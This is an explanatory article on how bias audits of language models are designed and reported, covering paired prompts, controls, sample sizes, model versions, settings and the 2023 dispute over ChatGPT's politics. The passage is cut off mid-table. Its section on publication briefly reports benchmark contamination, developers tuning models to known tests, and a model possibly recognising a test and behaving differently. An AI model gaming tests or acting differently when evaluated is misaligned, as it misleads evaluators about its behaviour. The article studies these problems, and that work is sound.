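# Bias audits of language models: what must be published about prompts, controls and sample sizes

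## What a bias audit compares and what makes it checkable

A bias audit of a language model tests whether the model's answers differ by group or viewpoint when nothing relevant to the task differs. Auditors have run these tests on hiring, medical advice, salary suggestions, shopping help and political questions. They usually change one detail in a request, often a name, keep everything else fixed, and measure how the answers change.

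Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with fourteen models. They took 6,006 real American job postings and wrote four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, giving 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same schooling, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers instructed each model to act as a hiring manager, gave it one posting and one candidate at a time, and required a "yes" or "no" answer on whether to offer a phone interview.

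GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in most of those pairs, so most pairs provide no information about which name it favoured. It said yes to the White name and no to the Black name in 953 pairs, and the reverse in 443. The difference of 510, divided by all 24,024 pairs, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names, the figure Gao and colleagues report. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap.

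Anyone can redo that subtraction, but interpreting the result is harder. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of hiring bias has reversed between generations of models, but their evidence for the older generation comes from a single model. Readers can see this only because they list every model they tested.

### From employers to models

The method is older than software that reads résumés. British researchers were sending out matched job applications by 1970. Researchers in the United States trained pairs of people, one White and one Black or Hispanic, and sent them to real interviews. No two people are alike in every way an employer might care about, and the testers knew what the study was for. Using testers was also expensive, so the samples stayed small.

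In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly assigned each résumé a White-sounding or an African-American-sounding name. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African-American-sounding names. Because of the random assignment, the two groups of résumés differed systematically only in the names, so the 3.2-point gap had to come from the names.

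Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment measured the effect of names on callbacks, which is not quite the effect of race. They cautioned that some employers may not notice a name, and that people with very distinctive names may not be typical of their group. Getting a callback is also not the same as getting a job. All of these limits apply when a language model reads the résumés.

Auditors later applied the same idea to automated systems such as online pricing and face recognition, and then to language models. In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score ten résumés under 32 names, with three wordings of the question and 50 repeats of each combination. This produced 48,000 scores on a scale of 1 to 100. With one wording, résumés with White names scored about a point higher than the others. With the other two, scores did not differ significantly by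 race.

A language model retains nothing between separate requests, so an auditor can send it the same résumé under two names as often as the budget allows. An employer would notice the duplicate, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send each employer different résumés and rely on random assignment of names to even out the differences between them.

Results from a model audit are also harder to interpret than callbacks from employers. Employers read applications in their own way, so a callback showed how that employer hired. In a model audit, the auditor writes the instruction, sets the permitted answers and decides how much information about the candidate the model sees. A "yes" therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and readers can't fully interpret it without seeing the prompt.

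### Four kinds of audit

Tests of hiring, lending and medical triage are audits of decisions. They measure gaps in who gets the interview, the loan or the treatment. One example, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), covers six families of models.

Other auditors use fixed sets of questions designed to bring out stereotypes. The best known is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this type of question: "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The options are Maria, John and "not answerable", which is correct. The score is either the share of correct answers or a measure of how far the wrong answers lean towards the stereotype.

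Audits of political slant compare viewpoints instead of people. The auditor may give the model statements from an opinion questionnaire, or ask it for the same piece of work on behalf of two opposing sides, such as a speech for each party, and compare the results. The assumption that nothing relevant differs is most open to dispute in this kind of audit. Two identical résumés deserve the same answer, but two policies may not have equally good evidence behind them, so the auditor has to say what an even-handed answer would look like.

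Finally, an audit can compare quality of service, or whether a system works equally well for different users. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, put questions in several English dialects to Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. Prompts in minoritized dialects got poorer answers, and typos widened the gap. In such a test, the cue is in the user's own writing, and the model isn't asked to judge anyone.

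Several groups have tested whether one bias audit can substitute for others. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, ranked seven models on short abstract tests of gender stereotypes about occupations, then had the same models write bedtime stories, user profiles and English exercises. The model that ranked least biased on the abstract tests was the least biased on the writing tasks no more often than expected by chance. The rankings also mostly differed among the three writing tasks.

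Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism and racism in people. Models with lower sexism scores tended to write more stereotyped reference letters. An auditor who relies on a questionnaire, including a political one, should therefore give readers some evidence that its scores predict the model's behaviour. Jung and colleagues used only one practical task per questionnaire, so their results don't show that questionnaires never predict behaviour.

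BBQ accuracy may reflect reasoning ability as well as bias. Desai and colleagues compared the rankings of 53 models across dozens of tests and found that rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. A model that answers "John" may be reproducing a stereotype, or it may be bad at noticing that the passage doesn't give the answer. BBQ accuracy is nonetheless often the only bias score that companies publish with a new model.

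Even within hiring, results can fail to carry over from one audit to another. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini answered yes for women 1.85 percentage points more often than for men. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* summarises an experiment on eleven models that also found slightly higher ratings for women. But when Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked GPT-4o-mini to estimate candidates' salaries, the estimates averaged $899 higher for the male version of a résumé. These results need not conflict, because the questions and the cues differed. Keita and colleagues changed pronouns, titles and descriptive words as well as names.

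### The working vocabulary

*Paired prompts* are prompts identical except for one detail: the same résumé, once headed Katie Burns and once Keisha Towns.

The *baseline* is the result under the comparison condition, and the auditor measures differences from it. If the Burns résumé averages 80 and the Towns résumé 79, and Burns is the baseline, the difference is −1. If the baseline is instead a request that gives no hint of identity, the auditor can also see whether one group gained or the other lost.

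A *control condition* isolates one cause by leaving out or replacing the detail under study. Keita and colleagues compared male and female résumés that differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in wording ("decisive" for men, "empathetic" for women). To separate these effects, they gave both versions of 300 résumés the same wording. Where name, title and pronouns still had a statistically detectable effect, it made up roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap. Without this control, a reader would have attributed the whole gap to name, title and pronouns.

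Controls can misbehave, too. Armstrong and colleagues had hoped to use nameless résumés as a neutral reference and headed half of them "Anonymous" and half "Anonymized". The two scored quite differently from each other, and they dropped both from the analysis. (They reported this, which is to their credit. Plenty of readers would otherwise assume that a blank is neutral.)

A *cell* is one combination of conditions, with its own number of responses. The audit by Armstrong and colleagues has 960 cells, each combining one name, one résumé and one wording, with 50 responses per cell. A study with a large total can still have small cells. Only 549 of Bertrand and Mullainathan's 4,870 résumés carried an African-American man's name.

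A *confidence interval* is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. For GPT-3.5-turbo, Gao and colleagues estimate a gap of 2.12 points, with an interval of 1.82 to 2.43. For GPT-5.4-mini, a model from 2026, the estimate is 0.14 points in favour of Black names, and the interval runs from 0.48 points in their favour to 0.21 points against them. This interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no bias, but also with a small one. A developer who cites such a result as evidence that a model is unbiased should print the interval next to it.

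A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were really none. For Bertrand and Mullainathan's full sample it is below 0.0001. For men alone it is 0.0513, just above the customary limit of 0.05. The gap among men (3.04 points) is nearly the same as in the full sample, but there were fewer men's résumés. Someone who saw only the p-values could wrongly conclude that the data show employers treating Black men more fairly than Black women.

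### Disclosure, design and truth

An audit raises three separate questions: whether the auditors reported it fully, whether they designed it well, and whether their conclusion is true. An audit can do well on any one of these and badly on another, but people who argue about audits tend to confuse them.

A fully public test set can still be flawed. Hofmann and colleagues showed several models pairs of tweets, one in African American English and one in Standard American English, and found that the models linked people who wrote in African American English with lower-prestige jobs and with crime. The standard versions came from an existing data set, for which paid online workers had "translated" the original tweets. Harvey and colleagues read the data set's instructions, which told workers to correct punctuation, spell out acronyms and delete emoticons. Many workers also removed swear words,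 against instructions. The pairs therefore differed in formality and profanity as well as in dialect, and a model might react to the swearing.

Harvey and colleagues could find this flaw only because the tweets and the instructions were public. The flaw weakens one piece of evidence for the original conclusion, but models may well treat dialect speakers worse. The Rufus audit, which used newly generated text, suggests that they do.

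The idea behind a test can also be wrong. *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (2023), a review of 77 papers that propose bias tests, gives the example of a test that demands the same answers about Austria and Somalia, which would require a model to ignore the fact that only Austria is landlocked. Even a well-designed test can be used to support too broad a claim. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled the same group by name, by dialect, by earlier conversation and by plain statement. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some of these cues suggested that Black users got more favourable answers, while others suggested that they got less favourable ones. An audit that uses only names, however well designed, therefore supports conclusions only about names.

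Sometimes a paper's published numbers do not fully support its summary. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at the AI security company Enkrypt AI write that models resist stereotypes when a question is openly about bias and reproduce them when it isn't, with differences of up to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 0.43 difference comes from GPT-5.4-mini, which showed the opposite pattern. On the questions openly about bias, which asked who should get a role or a resource, the model chose the stereotyped option every time it answered, compared with 57% of the time on sentence completions. Kumar and colleagues point out that it also refused far more of these questions (22.9% against 1.6%), so the resistance may lie in the refusals. But the refusal rate is a different measure from the 0.43 difference, and readers can weigh this explanation only because the paper reports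 both.

Whether an audit's conclusion is true also depends on conditions outside the test. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) examines models' choices between equally qualified candidates and between better and worse ones, and warns that good scores are necessary but not sufficient for real-world validity. An employer may use a different prompt or screen different kinds of applicants.

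Outsiders need full disclosure to assess whether an audit was well designed and whether its findings are true, though disclosure alone establishes neither. Without it, readers can only decide whom to trust, whether the claim comes from a critic with a striking screenshot or a company announcing that its model is fair.

### What a stranger would need

To repeat an audit without writing to its authors, a stranger needs:

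- the full text of every prompt, including the system message (the standing instruction that precedes the user's request) and the required form of answer;
- the whole test set, with an account of how the auditors chose or generated the names, résumés or questions;
- the model snapshot, meaning the fixed, dated version and not just the product name, along with the access route and the dates of the run;
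- the settings, such as the temperature (how much chance enters the choice of words), the length limit, and whether the model reasoned before answering;
- the baseline and every control condition, including those the auditors dropped;
- the number of answers in each cell, planned and obtained;
- the rule that turned answers into scores, and what happened to refusals and unreadable replies;
- the calculation itself, and how many comparisons the auditors tried;
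- the raw answers.

Gao and colleagues publish much of this, including the system message, the temperature and the pair counts, but their paper has no link to the raw answers. GPT-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, answered yes for 13% of candidates in the race comparison and 45% in the gender comparison, although both used the same prompt and pool of job postings. Gao and colleagues don't explain the jump. A setting may have changed between the two runs, or there may have been an error in reading the replies. The jump may not affect the race and gender gaps. With the raw answers, an outsider could probably find the cause in an afternoon.

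## Publishing the prompts, the model version and the settings

In the summer of 2023, outsiders were able to rebut a widely reported claim that ChatGPT leans left in about a week because the prompt and the model's name had been published. OpenAI has since retired the models involved, so the dispute has little bearing on today's chatbots, but it depended on most of the items that an auditor has to publish.

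### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT's politics

*More human than human* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2023) used the Political Compass, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "The freer the market, the freer the people". The model had to choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no middle option. It answered as itself, as an average Democrat and as an average Republican. The researchers ran the questionnaire 100 times, shuffling the statements each time, and averaged the answers to each statement.

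They then correlated the model's own average answers with those of the two invented voters. A correlation of 1 means two sets of answers rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.96 for the Democrat and −0.12, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for the Republican. Versions for Brazil and Britain gave 0.97 for a Lula supporter and 0.98 for a Labour supporter. The University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, announced that ChatGPT "shows a significant and systemic left-wing bias".

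In AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University replied that Motoki and his co-authors had tested text-davinci-003 rather than ChatGPT, which did not use that older OpenAI model. Motoki's team had disclosed this in an online appendix. They defended the choice there on the grounds that OpenAI described ChatGPT as based on its GPT-3.5 series, which included text-davinci-003. But few readers open an appendix, and the paper mentions ChatGPT 90 times, according to Birchtree's *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs*.

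Narayanan and Kapoor also put the 62 statements to ChatGPT. Asked directly, GPT-4 refused to give an opinion on 52, gave a straight answer to five, and on the other five said it had no personal opinions but then offered a viewpoint. GPT-3.5, which most people used because it was free, refused 33 and answered 24. In the original study the model had never refused. The published prompt may explain the difference, because it required a list in a fixed format, with no details about how the model chose. Narayanan and Kapoor guessed that OpenAI had trained its models to comply with such formats because other software often depends on them.

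Colin Fraser, another critic, found a more serious problem in the same prompt. Each line of the list had to contain the statement, the model's own choice, the average Democrat's choice and the average Republican's choice, in that order. When Fraser tried the prompt on ChatGPT, he too found more agreement with the Democrat, but when he put "Republican" before "Democrat", the model mostly agreed with the Republican. By his count, which Birchtree quotes, ChatGPT agreed with whichever party the prompt named first 81% of the time.

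The prompt also conflicts with how the paper describes the test. Motoki and colleagues present the model's own answers as its default, the ones it gives when asked without specifying any political side, "as most people would do". But the prompt had the model give its "default" answer on the same line as the answers of a Democrat and a Republican. People who ask a chatbot about free markets don't usually also ask it to imitate both parties.

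The researchers ran a check with 62 politically neutral statements, on which the answers for both invented voters closely matched the model's own. This check could not have detected the problem Fraser described, because if Democrats and Republicans would answer a statement alike, copying the first-named party looks the same as copying the second.

In a Mastodon post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *Claims About ChatGPT's Supposed Liberal Bias Are Wildly Overstated*, Narayanan listed four flaws and called them "*independently* fatal". That seems too harsh for the choice of model and the forced answer, which limit what the result applies to. A paper claiming only that text-davinci-003 gives left-leaning answers under a forced-choice prompt could have been sound despite both. The order effect, however, could have produced the whole result.

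It is unknown whether it did. Fraser's 81% comes from ChatGPT, not text-davinci-003, so it shows the effect the prompt can have on a related model. Someone could have settled the question by swapping the two parties and running text-davinci-003 again, but there was little time. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced the model's retirement on 6 July 2023, fifteen days before the journal accepted the paper, and shut it down on 4 January 2024.

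Narayanan and Kapoor thought ChatGPT might well express liberal views to users, but that this paper was little evidence of it. They also published every answer they had collected and how they had classified each one, so others could check their count in the same way. Their post is less precise about model versions, naming only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though by then each name had covered more than one snapshot in OpenAI's API (the interface software uses to send requests to a model).

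### The follow-up with open data

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel returned to the question in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (2025) and documented their test much better. They report using the GPT-4-0314 snapshot through the API at temperature 1, print their prompts, and provide data and code for download. They don't cite Narayanan, Kapoor or Fraser, so the paper is not a reply to them. But each request now names only one kind of person, which removes the problem Fraser had found with the order of the parties.

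The comparison changed too. The researchers asked the model 200 times to answer a Pew Research Center political quiz as an average American would, and compared the results with Pew's survey of real Americans. They then measured how closely each set of answers followed those of left-wing Americans. The slope was 0.752 for the model's average American and 0.447 for the real one, so the model's version was further to the left. This result describes how the model portrays other people, which may or may not match the answers it gives when a user asks for its own view.

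The quiz comparison uses 19 questions. Based on the published standard errors (0.164 and 0.070), the difference between the slopes is about 1.7 times its standard error, slightly below the usual threshold of 2. This calculation is rough because it treats the slopes as independent, but they aren't quite independent, since both come from the same questions. The data are public, so anyone can redo the calculation to account for this.

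The researchers answer a later objection, from Röttger and others, that people don't use chatbots to fill in questionnaires. They had GPT-4 write short essays on the quiz's themes from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. The general essays were closer to the left-wing ones on 13 themes and to the right-wing ones on four, with two ties. This pattern is weaker and more varied than the 0.96 from 2023, though the two measures are not on the same scale. The paper still uses "ChatGPT" and "GPT-4" interchangeably, although the quiz answers and essays came from the API, not the ChatGPT app.

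### The words the model receives

Auditors have to publish the exact wording of their prompts. In the 2023 dispute, GPT-4 gave a straight answer to 8% of the statements when asked directly, and to about 80% when Narayanan and Kapoor made it pick a multiple-choice option. Under the original prompt, text-davinci-003 answered every time. The description "we asked the model whether it agreed with 62 statements" could fit any of these tests.

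A summary of a prompt can also leave out an important sentence. The 2025 quiz prompt includes a line telling the model that its responses should not count as ChatGPT's own opinions. That line probably makes refusals rarer, and it changes what an answer means. Few authors would think to mention it when describing their method, but readers can see it if they have the full prompt.

The auditor should also publish the system message. Gao and colleagues told their models to act as a hiring manager, but an employer's system message might also tell the model to ignore names or to reject most applicants, and such instructions could change the gap in results between Black and White names. The developer of a consumer app writes its system message and may not publish it. The auditor should then record the message as unknown, so that readers don't assume there was none.

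Audits should also publish the permitted answers and their order. Motoki and his co-authors shuffled the 62 statements a hundred times but kept the two parties in the same order throughout. Repetition averages out random variation, but it doesn't remove an error that is the same in every round. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, was more careful when it tested ChatGPT in April 2023. Its researchers gave the model each assertion in two opposite forms, checked whether the order within the pair mattered, and found that it didn't. Order effects won't appear in every audit, so auditors should test for them.

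An audit of decisions needs to publish its full list of names. re:cinq's *Methodology* describes a résumé audit that used six: James Smith, Sarah Smith, Mohammed Al-Said, Aisha Okonkwo, Wei Chen and Maria Rodriguez. The list lets readers see that each group is represented by one name and that several names suggest more than one trait. If Aisha Okonkwo scores lower than James Smith, the cause could be her sex, her presumed religion, an association with Nigeria or something peculiar to that name. Readers could not see this if the report mentioned only "African names".

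The rest of the résumé has to be public too. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study of nine open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) in which the ordinary prose of résumés still revealed demographic identity after the researchers had removed the identifying details.

Readers also need to know whether the questions were asked in the same conversation. A language model produces each answer from all the text before it, so in a list of 62 statements the first answers can influence the later ones. AI Snake Oil reports strong evidence from Fraser that, partway through the long prompt, the model began to answer every statement the same way. Brookings opened a new chat for each query to avoid this. The 2025 study requested each essay independently but submitted the quiz questions together, in random order.

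### Which model answered

A developer can change which model a product name refers to. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot apps, warns that many updates are unannounced, so even a model identified by name can change. If an auditor publishes only the product name, readers cannot tell whether a failed replication means that the first result was wrong or that the model has changed.

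Gao and colleagues gave all fourteen models in their hiring audit the same prompt, so their results show how much can change between releases. The table covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, three of the four developers with more than one model in the audit. It leaves out Google's two models and OpenAI's open-weight model, GPT-oss-120b. A positive figure means the model gave more yes answers for White or male names, and a negative figure means it gave more for Black or female names.

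| Model | Release date given | "Yes" rate in race test | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (unclear) | +0.11 (unclear) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (unclear) | −5.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2024 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
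| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16 (unclear) | −0.53 |

"Unclear" marks gaps whose confidence interval includes zero. OpenAI's models showed a preference for White names, a preference for Black names or no clear preference, depending on the release. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by nearly six points, and the later Haiku by less than half a point. A statement such as "Claude favours female candidates" is therefore of little use without the model version.

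Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed the models away from the bias in their source texts, then past neutral, and finally back towards neutral. This is possible, but their data don't rule out other explanations. The two Llama models, for instance, differ almost ninefold in size as well as in release date.

The hiring study by Gao and colleagues doesn't give the model snapshot. It dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but re:cinq, which recorded exact versions, lists that model as claude-haiku-4-5-20251001, a snapshot from October 2025. Without the full version name, readers can't tell whether the study's date is a year early or the model was an earlier Haiku.

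The version of GPT-3.5-turbo matters more, because it is the study's only model from 2023 and the only one that favoured White names. OpenAI's retirement list shows versions from 1 March, 13 June and 6 November 2023 and 25 January 2024, but none from May 2023. OpenAI closed the March and June versions in September 2024, and in 2026 the plain name "gpt-3.5-turbo" pointed to the January 2024 version. The hiring study appeared in June 2026 and gives no run dates. If the researchers used the plain name that year, their "2023" model was a 2024 snapshot. The measured gap of 2.12 points would stand, but it would contradict their claim that no model from 2024 or later favours White names.

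They may have used the November 2023 version, which was still available, or collected the answers earlier. Nobody can now check by rerunning the model through OpenAI's standard API, because its shutdown was scheduled for 23 October 2026. GPT-4o-mini is due to follow on 14 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced GPT-4o-mini's retirement only three months ahead. Auditors who want their work to be repeatable in five years should include at least one model with downloadable weights.

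re:cinq has a workable method for auditors who can't avoid shifting names. Its team requested some models through labels such as "mistral-large-latest" around 20 May 2026, then checked on 29 May which snapshot each label stood for and published both. They admit that they hadn't fixed the versions when they collected the answers, and that a later run could reach different models.

Audits should publish the dates of their queries even when they identify the model precisely, because its answers can change if they draw on current information or if the developer changes the instructions around it. Fortune (2025) describes an MIT study of 16 million chatbot responses about the 2024 American election. Over the campaign, the responses increasingly associated Kamala Harris with words such as "charismatic" and "strategic", and Donald Trump with "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers caution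 that they can't say what caused the shifts. An undated audit from that autumn would be of little use, because readers couldn't tell whether it was done before or after a shift.

The same study found that answers changed when users said things like "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". Apps can store such remarks, so it matters whether researchers use an app or the API. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) explains that GPT-5.3 may answer a question differently through the chatbot than through the API because of system instructions and memories of earlier chats. Researchers can imitate some of these conditions, but not all of them are documented.

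Most auditors use the API because collecting thousands of answers by hand from an app is slow. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title, and cites work by Wang and others in which identical prompts drew different responses from bare model calls and from real users' ChatGPT or Gemini sessions. For health questions, *Challenges of Auditing* describes the size of the difference as largely untested. An API audit is good evidence about a hiring tool that a company builds on the API, but weaker evidence about what people see in the app. Readers can allow for this only if they know whether the auditor used the API or the app.

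### Settings, abandoned prompts and raw answers

At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely next word, which can exaggerate or hide differences in a yes-or-no audit. Suppose a model's chance of saying yes is 51% for one candidate and 49% for the other. At temperature zero it says yes to the first and no to the second, so a trivial difference looks like outright rejection. If the chances are 90% and 60%, it says yes to both, and a large difference disappears. Some of these distortions cancel out over thousands of varied pairs, but the size of the measured gap still depends on the temperature.

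Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and describe the resulting decisions as deterministic, which is nearly right. Motoki and colleagues point out that some variation remains at zero. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a proposal for checking AI providers' computations, attributes this kind of variation to hardware, for example to how graphics chips divide up work.

A setting can also differ between models in the same audit. re:cinq's team used a temperature of 0.7 for the models they reached through an API, but ran Claude through a command-line program that sets no explicit temperature. They warn readers that comparisons with Claude are therefore not strict. Without that note, a reader could mistake a difference in settings for a difference in bias. Auditors also can't treat a model's account of its own configuration as a record of it. In the 2023 study, the researchers set the temperature at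 0.7 partly because ChatGPT, when asked, gave that as its default. In consecutive answers, the same chatbot gave its parameter count as 774 million and 175 billion.

If a model can reason before answering, the auditor has to report whether reasoning was turned on. Gao and colleagues turned it off for the GPT-5 family, so their result for GPT-5.4-mini describes the model answering without reasoning. An employer who leaves reasoning on is using a setup they didn't test. If an audit omits the setting, readers can't tell which setup it tested.

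Auditors also have to list the prompts they tried and dropped. In the résumé-scoring audit by Armstrong and colleagues, one of three wordings produced a racial gap. Readers would have seen a clear bias if the researchers had published only that wording, and no bias if they had published only the other two. A critic who wants a striking result and a developer who wants a clean one face the same temptation to leave prompts out.

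The best protection is to register the plan publicly before collecting any answers. Vohra and Ravikiran did this for an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage, which *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* summarises. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference after they corrected for the number of tests. Because they fixed the 36 in advance, readers have no reason to suspect that they searched for wordings that gave no effect.

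Auditors need to report any changes they make to their plans midway. In the 2025 study, ChatGPT refused to create images from a right-wing perspective for three themes: racial equality, racial disparities and the acceptance of transgender people. Motoki and colleagues switched to a "moderate right-wing perspective" for their main tests and reported the change. Readers can therefore set those three themes aside, or ask whether a moderate version naturally looks more like the general one.

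The last item to publish is the raw answers, which become more valuable once the model is no longer available. OpenAI closed GPT-4-0314 in March 2026, so nobody can rerun the quiz on it through the standard API. But researchers can still use the 2025 data to check whether a few questions drive the result, or whether another way of averaging would change it. They could not do this with only the published averages.

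### The case against publishing

The usual objection to publishing this much is that a test becomes less reliable once it is public. Developers train models on text collected from the web, so a public test set and its answers can end up in the training data, which researchers call contamination. A developer can also deliberately tune a model to a known test. In either case, the model's score improves while its behaviour elsewhere stays the same.

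*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) lists the sources of several standard bias tests, including BBQ, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. All three are in public code repositories and date from 2020 to 2022, so the developer of any recent model could have collected them as training data. This doesn't prove that any model has memorised them, or that memorising them changed its score.

Stronger evidence comes from a coding benchmark that Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) described in a talk at Princeton. GPT-4 solved every problem from before 5 September 2021 and none of the later ones. Such a sharp break at one date is hard to explain by skill. Narayanan and Kapoor added that nobody could be sure whether skill explained GPT-4's passing results on legal and medical exams. Most bias tests leave the same uncertainty because their items have no dates to compare.

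Deliberate tuning is harder to document from outside. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) assumes that leading AI companies game benchmarks and proposes a way to stop them. In its pilot experiment, language models acting as judges changed some of their scores once the blinding was lifted, which supports blind scoring but does not measure how often companies tune to tests. Companies certainly have a motive to tune to BBQ, because they publish their accuracy scores on it with new models.

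How much contamination matters depends on the kind of test. BBQ has correct answers, and a model can learn them. A pair of résumés has no answer key, so merely having read the prompts gives a model less to copy, although a developer could still train it to treat candidates equally in that particular format. (A model may also recognise an unfamiliar prompt as a test and behave differently, which is a separate problem and one that secrecy doesn't solve.)

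Contamination and tuning tend to make a model look fairer than it is, so the objection applies mainly to audits that find no bias. When an audit with old, public prompts finds none, the result could reflect fair behaviour or familiarity with the test. A developer who cites a good score on a public test should therefore also give some evidence from fresh items. A critic who reports a bad score usually doesn't need to, because the publication of the prompts is unlikely to explain the bias.

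Publication cannot affect a finished audit, because a fixed snapshot has completed its training and cannot be contaminated afterwards. For a single study of existing models, such as the ones on politics and hiring above, there is no good reason to withhold anything once the answers are in. Publication becomes a problem when later audits reuse the same items, as with a standing benchmark that its owners want to use on each new release, because newer models may have been trained on those items.

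### Keeping a test private without asking for blind trust

The simplest compromise is to publish most of the items and hold back a random portion. If a model does much better on the public items than on the hidden ones, it has probably seen the public ones or something close to them. The split must be random because otherwise the hidden items may just be harder. But when an auditor sends hidden prompts to a company's API, the company receives them, so after one use their secrecy depends on what the company does with its records.

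Delayed release eventually lets everyone see everything, but the delay has to be short. The first GPT-5 snapshot dates from 7 August 2025, and OpenAI plans to shut it down on 11 December 2026, about sixteen months later. An auditor who tested it after six months and then waited a year to publish would release the prompts when nobody could run them on that model. If the prompts must stay secret for that long, others can check the result only from the raw answers.

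Some audits can publish a generator (the program, templates and lists that produce the prompts) instead of a fixed set of prompts. This would suit the hiring study well, because its prompts combine job postings, school and employer records, and names. Anyone could generate new prompts of the same kind, and a model that had memorised the old résumés would gain no advantage from them. A model could still be tuned to the format, however. Generators are also less suitable for written stereotype questions, because someone has to check that each new question makes sense.

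A cryptographic commitment solves a narrower problem. It proves that the auditor didn't alter the hidden set after seeing the results. The auditor joins the complete test set *m* to a long random string *r* and puts both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint:

*c* = Hash(*m* ‖ *r*)

The auditor publishes the fingerprint *c* before the test and reveals the test set *m* and the random string *r* later, so that anyone can recompute the fingerprint. Changing a single name in one résumé would change the fingerprint, and finding another test set with the same one is practically impossible. Without the random string, an outsider who guessed the test questions could confirm the guess by hashing them and comparing the result with *c*.

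*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* proposes recording such commitments on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. For most audits, a dated post on a public archive would probably be enough. Either way, the commitment doesn't prove that the questions were good or that the auditor reported all the answers. An auditor could commit to ten test sets and later reveal only the one with the most convenient result. Readers therefore need a list of all the auditor's commitments, with an explanation for any test set the auditor didn't reveal.

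Supervised access addresses the leak of prompts through the API. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the evaluators keep their prompts confidential and the developer keeps the model's weights confidential, while the test runs inside hardware that encrypts its memory. The paper reports tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the private version of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and on a private set of prompts about harmful content in Singapore. Neither test was a bias audit, but the method doesn't depend on the subject of the prompts.

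This only works if everyone trusts the hardware and the developer agrees to take part. *IMMACULATE* describes the alternative, a mathematical proof that a computation ran correctly, which reveals nothing about the weights and gives stronger guarantees but costs much more. An outside critic with a small budget will get neither, so publishing everything at once remains the cheapest way for them to be believed. A company that cites its own private test can instead let an independent auditor inspect the prompts, but it still has no reason to hide the number of prompts, the model snapshot, the settings or the scoring rule, because knowing these would not help a model pass.

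## How the form of the question changes the measured bias

Two auditors can give the same model the same résumés under the same names, publish everything, and still reach opposite verdicts because one asked for a score and the other for a choice. Suppose a model leans very slightly towards James over Mary when their résumés are identical. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it behaves as if it gave James 81 points out of 100 and Mary 80, every time. Six audits of this model would find the following:

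| What the auditor asks for | James | Mary | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score out of 100 | 81 | 80 | 1 point |
| Yes or no, if the model says yes from 70 points | yes | yes | none |
| Yes or no, if the model says yes from 81 points | yes | no | 100 percentage points |
| A choice of one candidate | always | never | 100 percentage points |
| A choice, if the model calls gaps under 3 points a tie | tie | tie | none |
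| $10,000 divided in proportion to the points | $5,031 | $4,969 | $62 |

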